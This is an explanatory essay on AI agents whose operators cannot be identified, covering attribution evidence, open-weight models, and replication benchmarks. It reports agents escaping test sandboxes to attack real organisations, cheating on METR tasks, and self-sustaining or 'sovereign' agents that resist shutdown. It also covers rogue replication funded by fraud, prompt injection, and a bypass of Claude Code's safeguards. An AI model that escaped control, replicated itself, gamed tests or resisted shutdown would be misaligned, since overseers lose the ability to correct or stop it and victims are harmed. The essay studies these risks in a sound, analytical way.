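# AI agents of unknown origin on the internet, and the difficulty of knowing what they want

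## What it means not to know who is acting online

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing, sending messages or running code, to reach a goal. Companies sell agents as office assistants and web browsers, hobbyists run them on home computers, and criminals use them to break into networks. Someone who receives an agent's message, or finds its traces in a server log, often cannot tell which organisation trained the model, who started the agent or what that person wanted it to do. An agent is unattributed if the people it affects cannot identify its operator or developer. Attribution means establishing which model, account or person is behind an observed action.

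Anonymity on the internet is much older than AI agents. Agents complicate it because they choose their own steps, so even the person who started one may not know what it is doing.

### The parts of an agent

People in the field used the word "agent" loosely for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on defining an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A few weeks later, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's vaguer definition, "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user", which would include a nightly backup script. Willison's definition is more useful here because it specifies tools, a loop and a goal.

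Whoever builds the agent writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and a user adds a task. Ordinary software, called the scaffolding, combines these with a description of the available tools and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a web page. It cannot open the page itself, so the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this loop as continuing until the model gives a final answer.

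Memory lets an agent carry information from one session to the next. According to *Memorix* (2026), some of this memory is in rule files, which the scaffolding loads in full before the loop begins, while other files enter the text the model reads only when the agent opens them. Two agents built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently.

An agent's underlying model receives the builder's instructions, the user's task and the contents of a stranger's web page as one long text, so it can treat sentences on the page as orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It means that the person controlling an agent at a given moment may not be the person who started it.

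### Developer, vendor and operator

Three parties are usually behind an AI agent. The developer trained the model, the vendor hosts it and answers the agent's calls to it, and the operator started the agent and gave it its task.

Sometimes one company fills two of the roles. When a customer uses ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI is both developer and vendor. Often the developer and vendor are different companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that almost all ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, even where another firm sold the agent. HubSpot, for example, sells a kit that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models. The businesses cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way they will use their agents. Hosting firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI also act as vendors for models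 that others developed.

The owner of the computer an agent runs on may not be its operator, either. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and an attack on a coding assistant that put OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Anyone who traced one of those agents to its network address would have reached a victim. A vendor account can also lead to the wrong person. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports on an agent designed to use other people's access to models.

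### Four questions that people run together

When an online actor may be an AI agent, asking who it is can mean asking whether it is a person or an AI, which model it is, who runs it, or what it is trying to achieve.

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer maintains a small software library for unpacking compressed files. An eight-day-old account named rowan-k sends her a change to the code that checks incoming files. She replies that she has doubts about it. Rowan-k answers politely within a minute, with test results, and writes eleven more times over the next week to press her to accept the change.

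Suppose the profile of rowan-k carries the label "automated account", and the label is true. The maintainer now knows that she is dealing with an AI and knows nothing else. She is also lucky to have the label. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling outsiders by default that they were dealing with an AI. (They read public documents and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may do so without saying it anywhere.)

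If a marker left in the code shows which model wrote it, that doesn't establish that the account posting it is an agent, because a person could have asked the model for the code and pasted it in by hand. Even when the model is known, there are still a huge number of possible operators, because so many products use the same three model families.

A consultancy might instead write to say that rowan-k is one of its accounts. The maintainer would then know who operates the account, but not whether an employee or an agent typed the messages. If it was an agent, she still wouldn't know which model it used, since some agent products let customers switch between several. Even the consultancy may be unable to explain why the account kept pressing.

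Finally, suppose rowan-k accidentally pastes a line into a message that reads, "Get this change accepted before the March release." That line is the assigned task, but any manager could have sent it to an employee, or any operator to an agent.

The stray line still leaves part of the fourth question open, because an agent's assigned task can differ from the aim its actions serve. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes operators who deploy an agent to do harm from operators who never wanted the harm. In one of its hypothetical cases, a company instructs an agent to reduce cancellations, and the agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment. In another, an instruction injected into a web page redirects an agent from a harmless task to copying out private data. The recipient of twelve insistent messages could be dealing with any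 of these situations. Saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for the aim its actions tend towards, and does not imply an inner life.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the task. The maintainer can reject a bad change on its merits without answering any of the four questions. A platform that forbids automated accounts needs the first answer, someone reporting a faulty model needs the second, and a court needs the third. The maintainer needs the fourth to judge what rowan-k will try next.

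### Who holds which evidence

Different parties hold the facts that would settle these questions. Chocron and colleagues mainly describe a gap in knowledge between the affected party and the vendor, but the operator holds the rest of the facts.

| Party | What it can observe | What it usually cannot observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who run the affected site | Posts, requests, account names, network addresses, times | The model, the vendor account, the instructions |
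| Vendor | Text going into and out of the model, time, session, customer account | What the agent did with the output, its tools, the machine it ran on |
| Operator | The task, system prompt, tools, scaffolding and local logs | The workings of the model, and with some products its full written reasoning |

In the invented case, the site that hosts the library has rowan-k's login address and all twelve messages. If the agent used a hosted model, the vendor has the text of those messages too, but it is stored under a customer account among a huge number of other sessions, and nothing there shows that anyone has complained. Only the operator knows what it asked the agent to do. Evidence was also split in the July 2026 intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated their own side, and the intrusion was attributed when the two investigations were connected.

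Network traffic is of limited help in identifying agents. Staufer and colleagues found that, as of the end of 2025, the companies behind 7 of the 30 agents published stable identifiers and address ranges that a site could check a visitor against. Six agents presented themselves as an ordinary browser, and only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

Affected parties may also not notice that they have evidence. According to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, India's computer emergency team reported in October 2026 that organisations whose records agents had read found out only after the agents' developers reviewed their own activity.

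The records most useful to an investigator are the least public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records needed to explain an incident, including the prompts, the outside content the agent read, the scaffolding's logs, the model's responses and its chain of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it acts). Public incident databases draw mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions and contain almost none of this. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already proposed that logs could tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices, but vendors may not keep them for long. According to the 2025 paper, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs that year for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the vendor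 stored nothing unless the law required it. A victim who takes two months to find an intrusion may therefore identify the right vendor but find that it no longer has the records.

### Agents with no vendor to ask

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, alter and run. If an operator uses such a model through a hosting firm, the firm has an account for the operator and usually keeps logs. If the operator runs the model on its own hardware, no outside company receives the text of its calls to the model, and the operator can delete any logs or never keep them.

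The developer of an open-weight model cannot identify who is using it either. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that once developers release weights, they can no longer monitor deployments or trace misuse back to its source. Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, which makes this admission somewhat more credible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that providers of closed models can apply stronger controls and monitoring.

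It can be hard to tell even which model is acting. Open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution across several countries, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, and people have tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The organisation that trained the original model may never have seen the version that writes to the maintainer.

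It is uncertain how many harmful agents run on self-hosted models. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise, which limits their misuse to well-resourced actors. Chocron and colleagues, who leave self-hosted models out of their scope, think most capable agents, including malicious ones, will continue to use vendors for convenience and quality. They cite known attacks that relied on hosted models, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Vendors' logs are one of the main ways such attacks are discovered, and an attack without a vendor leaves no such logs. An operator who uses no vendor may still be traceable, since investigators can follow rented servers, payments and network records, as they do with human intruders.

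### Scripted bots, agents and human attackers

Automated accounts were common on social networks well before language models existed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes older influence campaigns as repetitive, manually scheduled and rigidly scripted. Detection systems could therefore find them by looking for accounts whose activity was too similar to be independent. A match showed both that the accounts were coordinated and which ones belonged together.

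Agents can weaken both inferences. An agent can vary its wording and the hours it is active, remember earlier conversations, and adapt to replies. A fleet of agents, meaning many doing similar tasks in parallel, need not be recognizable as a fleet. A swarm, in which the agents also communicate and coordinate, could divide the work so that no two accounts do the same thing.

An analyst trying to establish purpose can read a captured script to see the steps it will take. An agent's captured instructions, however, may contain only a goal, and the steps depend on what the agent encounters.

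Schroeder and colleagues present much of their case as a projection, and there is still little evidence for fully autonomous swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components are already emerging, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown such swarms to be in wide use.

Human attackers are also hard to identify, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that existing methods work for individual incidents, where investigators combine platform records, financial trails and legal orders until they reach a person. But they worry about volume, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations while agents act at machine speed. They cite a 263% rise in submissions of software vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025, which shows how manual review can fall behind but is not a count of incidents involving agents.

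Practitioners disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security says that AI makes it easier for attackers to imitate one another, which once took real expertise. Tim Chang of Thales says, in effect, that the same tools help defenders examine traffic. Both men work for security companies, and neither gives figures.

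A human intrusion has at least one person behind it who meant to intrude, but investigators who trace an agent's intrusion to its operator may find that the operator never intended one.

### Kinds of evidence

Research on unattributed agents draws on five kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. One is argument about what could happen if agents gained certain abilities or escaped certain controls. A good argument shows which conditions a danger depends on, but it cannot show that those conditions hold.

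In a laboratory test, researchers choose the model, the instructions and the tools, so they know all three before they watch what the agent does. Such tests can show that a behaviour is possible, but how well they predict its frequency on the open internet depends on how closely they resemble conditions there.

Measurements of AI agents count web requests, accounts, or disclosures in product documents. They depend on a rule for recognising an agent, so they miss any agent that passes for a person.

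Case investigations start from traces of real events and work backwards. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026), in *Rogue Agents Investigation*, spent 48 hours examining public data and inferred the agents' likely original task from what they had searched for. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, could link only some of the activity they found to agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. These investigations provide the most direct evidence of what agents have done, but they cover only agents that left traces someone thought to look for.

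Some studies test proposed defences. Chocron and colleagues, for example, tested canaries, which are distinctive signals that an authorised body places where an agent will read them. A vendor can later search its logs for these signals. Their trial on messaging agents used synthetic conversations, and the method works only if the vendor keeps logs and agrees to search them.

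## Scenarios: how agents without a known developer could spread

People were warning about AI agents of unknown origin before agents could do much. In March 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman how anyone would know if language models were already directing most of the conversation on Twitter, and said that we wouldn't. He was also certain that capable open-weight models with few or no safety controls would soon be common. No single company can fix the problem he described, since OpenAI can monitor its own customers but not people who run another developer's model at home.

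In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) described three ways an AI could come to have a harmful goal. A person might give it one on purpose. An AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its work. Competition among AI systems might also favour those that act to preserve themselves. Bengio was writing about systems more capable than any that existed then, and he had no real cases to cite. Since then, there has been at least a small real example of most of the ways such agents could spread.

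### Criminals and hobbyists

A criminal can retrain a downloaded open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it without a vendor. In July 2023 the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot that was sold on criminal forums and was good at writing fraudulent business email. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 whose developer had no part in the service. WormGPT only wrote text, so a person still had to send the messages and collect the money, but an agent could do more of that work.

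Criminals do not always take this route, even when they advertise it. In 2025 the network security company Cato Networks examined newer products sold under the WormGPT name and found that one passed its customers' requests to Grok. Because xAI hosts Grok, it could shut that product off.

Hobbyists can lose track of an agent without meaning any harm, but one early experiment was meant to alarm people. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent, told it to destroy humanity, and named it ChaosGPT. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter, but achieved nothing else. Because Auto-GPT relied on OpenAI's models, OpenAI could have stopped it by closing one account, though people who read the posts had no way to tell whose account that was.

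An abandoned agent normally stops when its credit runs out or somebody turns off the machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on agents that fund themselves, considers what happens if an agent can buy its own computing power. The agent might then keep running after its operator loses interest or disappears. The paper suggests that people could release such agents for profit or as an open-ended experiment, much as others once released Bitcoin. Even if the person who started the agent is easy to find, they might not be able to help stop it.

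### Escaped agents and stolen weights

Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed that their agents had got past restrictions during cybersecurity tests and attacked real organisations. The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-known case. These agents had a developer and an operator, often the same company, but the people whose systems they entered could not see who they were.

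Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* offers an explanation that doesn't assume they had hidden ambitions. Developers train models by rewarding them for solving a problem by any means they find, or at least for convincing a grader that they have solved it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent that treats barriers as part of the problem may also try to get out of its sandbox.

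When an agent gets out of a sandbox, its model usually keeps running on the company's hardware, so the company can shut it down if it notices the escape. If someone steals the weights, the company loses that option, because the thief can run the model on hardware the company doesn't control.

Model weights have leaked before. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving researchers access to its LLaMA model, someone posted the weights publicly. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Neither leak needed a sophisticated attack, and both developers found out quickly because the leakers published the files. A government or criminal group that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might first learn of it from the behaviour of an agent whose origin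 it could not identify.

### Deniable agents for states

States have reasons to want agents that nobody can trace to them. In October 2026 Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on documents that the US Army had circulated to possible contractors for a program codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* summarises the documents. Army Cyber Command wants an agent that can enter an opponent's network, find its target, and disable or delete it. One slide describes a test in which the agent starts on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network, and builds copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Operators can set triggers in advance that determine what the agent attacks and where. The agent should contact the Army as little as possible, hide any transmissions it must make, and erase itself when finished,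 ideally before the victim notices.

Neither Help Net Security nor Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* reports that the Army listed deniability as an aim. Still, an agent with the properties they describe would leave investigators very little evidence of who was behind it.

The program is at an early stage, with no sign of a working tool in use. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* reports that the Army's partners reviewed 65 proposals, heard five companies present in early October, and on 8 October chose one candidate for a future contract.

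Critics worry most about the path an agent takes to its target. Tom's Hardware reports that Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility and take that down too. William Marcellino, a behavioral scientist at the research organisation RAND, which advises the US government, said that current public AI lacks the judgement that lets commanders trust a young soldier with a loaded weapon.

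The Army's public account is more cautious than the program documents. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told a conference on 12 October that a human is currently in the loop for everything the command's agents do, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. The planned ECHOTRIBBLE tool would mostly lack this safeguard, since according to its project page it "must operate with minimal human oversight". The two statements are compatible, because Eubank was describing present practice and also said the command would give its agents more autonomy as they proved themselves.

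Other governments face the same temptation. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy commits the United States to using agentic AI for "network defense and disruption". It also cites Anthropic's November 2025 assessment that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is a precedent for a deniable weapon spreading further than planned. It reached many thousands of machines outside its target, and no government has officially admitted to writing it. The worm followed a fixed script and had a date after which it would stop spreading. If an AI agent used as a deniable weapon failed to erase itself, the people who found it would have no such script to read, and its operator would be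 unwilling to come forward.

### Sovereign agents

A sovereign agent has no operator directing it and tries to keep itself running indefinitely. In November 2026, Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in a report that such agents are more dangerous than the ones that escaped from tests that summer. He calls the escaped agents "persistent agents" because they kept working on a task past the limits set for them. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) distinguishes agents that go rogue on a task from agents that never stop.

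According to Digi24, Hayum describes three ways an agent could become sovereign. Somebody could tell it to survive, somebody could give it a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or the agent could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. In the first case, the goal of surviving comes from a person, so the agent needs no unexpected change of goal and only has to be good enough at surviving.

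People have already tried to build agents of this kind. Hayum gives the example of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could earn its own existence, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum accepts that agents had limited abilities at the time, but thinks they have advanced considerably since. An agent that fit the developers' description would have to work without supervision, obtain and spend its own money, move or copy itself between computers, and adapt when conditions changed. In laboratory experiments, agents have done some of this copying, though under conditions that researchers arranged.

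Hayum fears an irreversible outcome. If sovereign agents built a hidden and decentralised infrastructure, nobody could shut them down. He imagines a varied population of increasingly intelligent agents as a permanent part of society, with some attacking critical infrastructure or training more capable successors. This scenario depends on agents building that infrastructure, and the report's evidence for this is a trend in abilities rather than any agent known to have done it.

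His eight recommendations include testing for sovereign agents in secure environments and tightening identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. According to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, he also wants developers and deployers of such agents to be liable for the damage. Liability would work poorly when nobody knows who is behind an agent, because a victim needs somebody to sue. Payment and identity checks avoid this problem because a bank can refuse an account to a customer it cannot verify, even if it does not know which model is behind the application.

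### METR's rogue replication model

Two years before the CNAS report, METR examined in detail whether a population of such agents could sustain itself. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) uses "rogue" for agents that no human controls, a narrower category than agents that exceed their instructions. Its scenario has five steps.

1. A capable model's weights spread beyond its developer's control, through open release, theft or escape.
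2. Some agents running on those weights come to operate without anyone directing them.
3. The agents earn money, much of it perhaps from fraud, and spend it on computing power to run more copies.
4. They avoid being shut down as their numbers grow.
5. The resulting population does serious harm, for example through cyberattacks.

For the third step, the authors looked at business email fraud, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. This takes research, writing and patience, which suits a language model. The authors asked what agents could afford if they captured 5% of this market. They expected the agents' lack of legal identity to make buying hardware harder, but thought ordinary customer checks would not delay them for long. Agents might also buy consumer graphics cards, which by the authors' estimate made up about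 a tenth of the computing power then available for running models.

One analysis, which drew on consultations with specialists, concluded that agents could probably hide most of their computers from anyone trying to shut them down if they divided them among many small sites and used known methods of staying anonymous competently. That competence matters a great deal, because human criminals know these methods too, and police regularly catch them through a single careless login or payment. The conclusion was an expert judgement that nobody had tested with real agents.

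Researchers found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but they disagreed about how large the population of agents would become. One reason to doubt that it would grow large is competition from human criminals, who can run the same models and already have accomplices, bank accounts and legal identities. If these criminals take most of the money available from fraud, agents without operators may stay few and poor. But an agent that puts all its income into more copies could grow faster than a gang that spends its income on other things.

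METR decided not to prioritize this threat model. The scenario depends on a chain of conjectures, and it was unclear whether agents without operators would add much to the harm that people could do with the same models. As an illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the whole scenario would have about a 33% chance. At 50% a step, the chance would be about 3%. But a more capable model would make several steps easier at once, so their probabilities could rise together. METR still thought it worth tracking abilities such as acquiring resources and evading shutdown, because other dangerous scenarios also require them.

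### What fraud could pay for

The claim about revenue can be checked with a short sum. Let *L* be the yearly losses to business email fraud and *p* the price of renting one GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, for an hour. A year has 8,760 hours. If agents take 5% of *L* and spend all of it on renting GPUs around the clock, the number they can afford is

GPUs = 0.05*L* / (8,760*p*).

Losses of $3 billion would give the agents $150 million to spend. At $2 an hour, a GPU costs $17,520 a year, so the agents could pay for about 8,600 GPUs for a year.

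The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $2.77 billion in losses to this kind of fraud in 2024. Its yearly totals for 2022 to 2024 all fall between $2.7 billion and $3 billion, so updating *L* changes little. The GPU rental price matters more. In 2025, specialist firms rented out Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, and the large cloud companies often charged more.

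| Yearly losses (*L*) | Price per GPU-hour (*p*) | GPUs affordable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3 billion | $2 | about 8,600 |
| $2.77 billion | $2 | about 7,900 |
| $2.77 billion | $3 | about 5,300 |
| $2.77 billion | $4 | about 4,000 |

Several thousand GPUs would be a lot for a criminal group but not for an AI company. xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had more than 200,000 by mid-2025.

This calculation leaves out most of the difficulties. It assumes the 5% share, which is disputed. It counts victims' losses as the agents' income, although banks freeze some transfers and money launderers keep part of the rest. It also omits how the agents would get started. A large open-weight model may need a server with eight GPUs, which costs about $140,000 a year at $2 per GPU per hour. A newly abandoned agent would have to earn at that rate almost immediately or start with a smaller, less capable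 model.

Other omissions make the result too low. Agents could earn money in other ways, including legal ones, and they could break into computers instead of renting them. The number of agents could also exceed the number of GPUs. At eight GPUs per copy of the model, 8,600 GPUs would run about 1,070 copies, but each copy can serve many agents at once. The calculation shows that fraud on the present scale could support a sizeable population of agents, but not that any agent could earn the money.

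### How far open-weight models lag

Both METR's scenario and the criminal route become more worrying as open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months.

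The two estimates used different methods, so the gap did not necessarily shrink by three quarters in eleven months. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can tune a model to do well on familiar tests. An agent that has to support itself needs to recover from mistakes over days or weeks, which most benchmarks barely measure. The comparison covers only released models, not those that companies are testing privately.

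Even a lag of a year gives defenders limited time. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot withdraw them, and anyone who keeps a copy can run it indefinitely. Novosti reports that Hayum wants the United States to lead an international effort to restrict open-weight releases. Restrictions could delay the next model, but they would not affect the ones people already have, and a developer in a country outside the agreement could still release its own.

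### Why their goals would differ

In a crisis exercise designed by RAND, participants advised the US president on a cyberattack that the government could not attribute. A week later in game time, they learned that it came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure "without known motives". They then knew what kind of actor they faced, but still didn't know what it would do next. If agents spread by all the routes above, they probably wouldn't share a single motive.

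The agents' training would differ, because developers reward different behaviour and a model can learn something its developer did not intend, as with the agents that cheated on METR's tasks. Their instructions would vary even more. A fraudster, an army and a student could all download the same model and use it for unrelated tasks. Operators also retrain models, which adds further variety, and an agent with long-term memory could act on a note that nobody remembers writing.

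Selection can also make self-sustaining agents common, even if nobody chose that result. Suppose hobbyists abandon 1,000 agents, and 20 of the agents happen to have instructions or notes that lead them to renew their own server rental. The other 980 stop within a few months. Anyone who studies the survivors a year later will find only agents that keep themselves running, although hardly any of the hobbyists wanted that. If the survivors also copy themselves, including their instructions and notes, the trait spreads.

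Evolution needs inherited variation, but a copied model has exactly the same weights as the original. Selection among copies would therefore act mainly on their instructions, memory and surrounding software, unless the agents could retrain themselves. Most agents are also built on a few models, so they may share habits even when their tasks are unrelated.

Agents with different goals may also behave alike. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out that any sufficiently capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its computing power, money, credentials and copies, because losing them would frustrate the objective. The agent need not be conscious. An agent built to steal and one built to run a weather archive forever could both hide a backup. Someone who found the backup would learn something about how the agent was likely to respond to a threat, but not which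 goal it had.

### Amodei's forecast of a botnet

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. In it he considered a swarm like the one that broke into Hugging Face, similarly misaligned but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to seize the whole internet and hold it through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* reports. Amodei thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

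Amodei was describing what a swarm might be able to do. AgenPress' *L'Intelligenza Artificiale potrebbe controllare Internet in 6-12 mesi* (2026) rightly calls this a risk scenario and not a firm prediction. It also notes that in Anthropic's own incidents that year, single instances of Claude acted without coordinating with others, so the forecast extrapolates from one well-documented swarm. Amodei also used the forecast to support a three-part plan for slowing down. Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026) reports that he committed Anthropic to the first part. Altman agreed with him and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators.

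Opinion outside the companies was split. Sabin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that experts doubted whether such a botnet was feasible. Eight days later, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* that researchers found it increasingly plausible that AI could break away to pursue its own agenda. Sanger and Volz wrote in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown, while many others thought the warnings were inflated.

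The largest open-weight models take up hundreds of gigabytes and will not fit on a typical home computer, let alone a router or a camera, so most machines in a botnet could not run the model that controlled them. A swarm of agents could instead run its models on a few powerful servers and use the other machines to carry out orders. Defenders would then have fewer machines to find, though a capable swarm would presumably try to move or duplicate those servers. The Mirai botnet used a similar arrangement in 2016, when it infected several hundred thousand cameras, routers and similar devices with a simple program that took orders from central servers. One attack with it made major websites unreachable for much of a day, which was a serious disruption but far short of control of the entire internet.

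If the swarm relied on a hosted model, the vendor could cut it off. This is a strong objection as long as the most capable models stay on their developers' computers. It weakens if somebody steals the weights or open-weight models become good enough for the job. Even a vendor with full control has to notice the problem before it can act.

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* notes that more advanced AI can also detect malicious activity and carry stronger safeguards. If developers give defenders early access, defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to find and repair weaknesses. But owners of old routers and cameras often never install updates, and some manufacturers have stopped issuing them, so many devices would stay open to attack even if an AI found every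 flaw.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a more general reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new methods slowly. They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be very good at a task and still lack the access, money or authority to do much with it, and societies can keep it that way through ordinary security measures and resilient institutions. Slow adoption may not limit malicious software, which can spread without institutions adopting it. Mirai's victims, for example, never chose to install it. But the distinction between capability and power still applies, because a swarm that seized millions of devices would have to hold them while internet providers, manufacturers and governments worked to take them back.

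Amodei's forecast window runs from March to September 2027. The forecast will be hard to score even if no botnet appears by then, because he said a swarm could be capable of a takeover, not that one would attempt it. It would be better to run controlled tests of whether agents can take over large simulated networks and keep them while defenders with equally good models try to remove them.

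## Tests of whether agents can keep going without an operator

An agent without an operator has to find a computer to run on, get the money to pay for it, copy its model there, and keep running when a server fails or somebody tries to remove it. Researchers have tested most of these abilities one at a time, nearly always telling the agent what to do and making the task easier than it would be on the open internet.

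### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built RepliBench to track the abilities behind autonomous replication, in which an agent obtains computing power and runs copies of itself without human help. Its 20 tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial firms require of new customers. A model's score is the share of its attempts that succeed, and AISI normally runs each task ten times.

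AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for a subset of 11 tasks, which cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

AISI broke down the scores of the five best models from the third quarter of 2025 and found that they were much better at obtaining computing power and money than at the other tasks. They struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and to keep access to them. An agent with those abilities could rent a server but fail to copy itself there, so it would still depend on whoever was already running it.

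Success at the early stages slightly weakens the case for Hayum's proposal to hold agents back with payment and identity checks. The effect is small because AISI simplified the tasks, a real bank can freeze an account weeks after opening it, and a real agent would have to get through all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try to. Researchers assigned replication to the agents in these tests, and AISI had no evidence of any model attempting it spontaneously.

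Obtaining money once also doesn't show that an agent can support itself. Anthropic came closer to testing this in Project Vend, where an agent ran a small kiosk in the company's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the agent lost money at first and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Newer models and tools later made the kiosk profitable, though legal problems and manipulation by people continued. Anthropic had supplied the premises and the customers. The kiosk would also need very high sales to cover the roughly $140,000 a year that a server for a large open-weight model can cost.

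### Copying from machine to machine

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the stage at which the RepliBench models had struggled. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports how often agents broke into a vulnerable server and copied everything needed to run a model onto it. In less than a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

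Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of those models on their own servers, so the agents in these runs presumably copied some other model. Palisade's result with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, is more relevant to agents that have no vendor. After a single prompt, the model spread across four machines on three continents, with each copy breaking into the next machine without human help.

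Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist who had no part in the study, was not very alarmed. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports his objection that Palisade had deliberately put the weaknesses in the servers. He likened such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the same agents to achieve far less in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also doubted that a model could spread unnoticed, since copying itself to each new machine might require sending 100 gigabytes across the network. This objection is strong for the largest models, but Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and less if compressed. Many companies don't monitor their networks, though one that does would probably still notice a transfer of that size.

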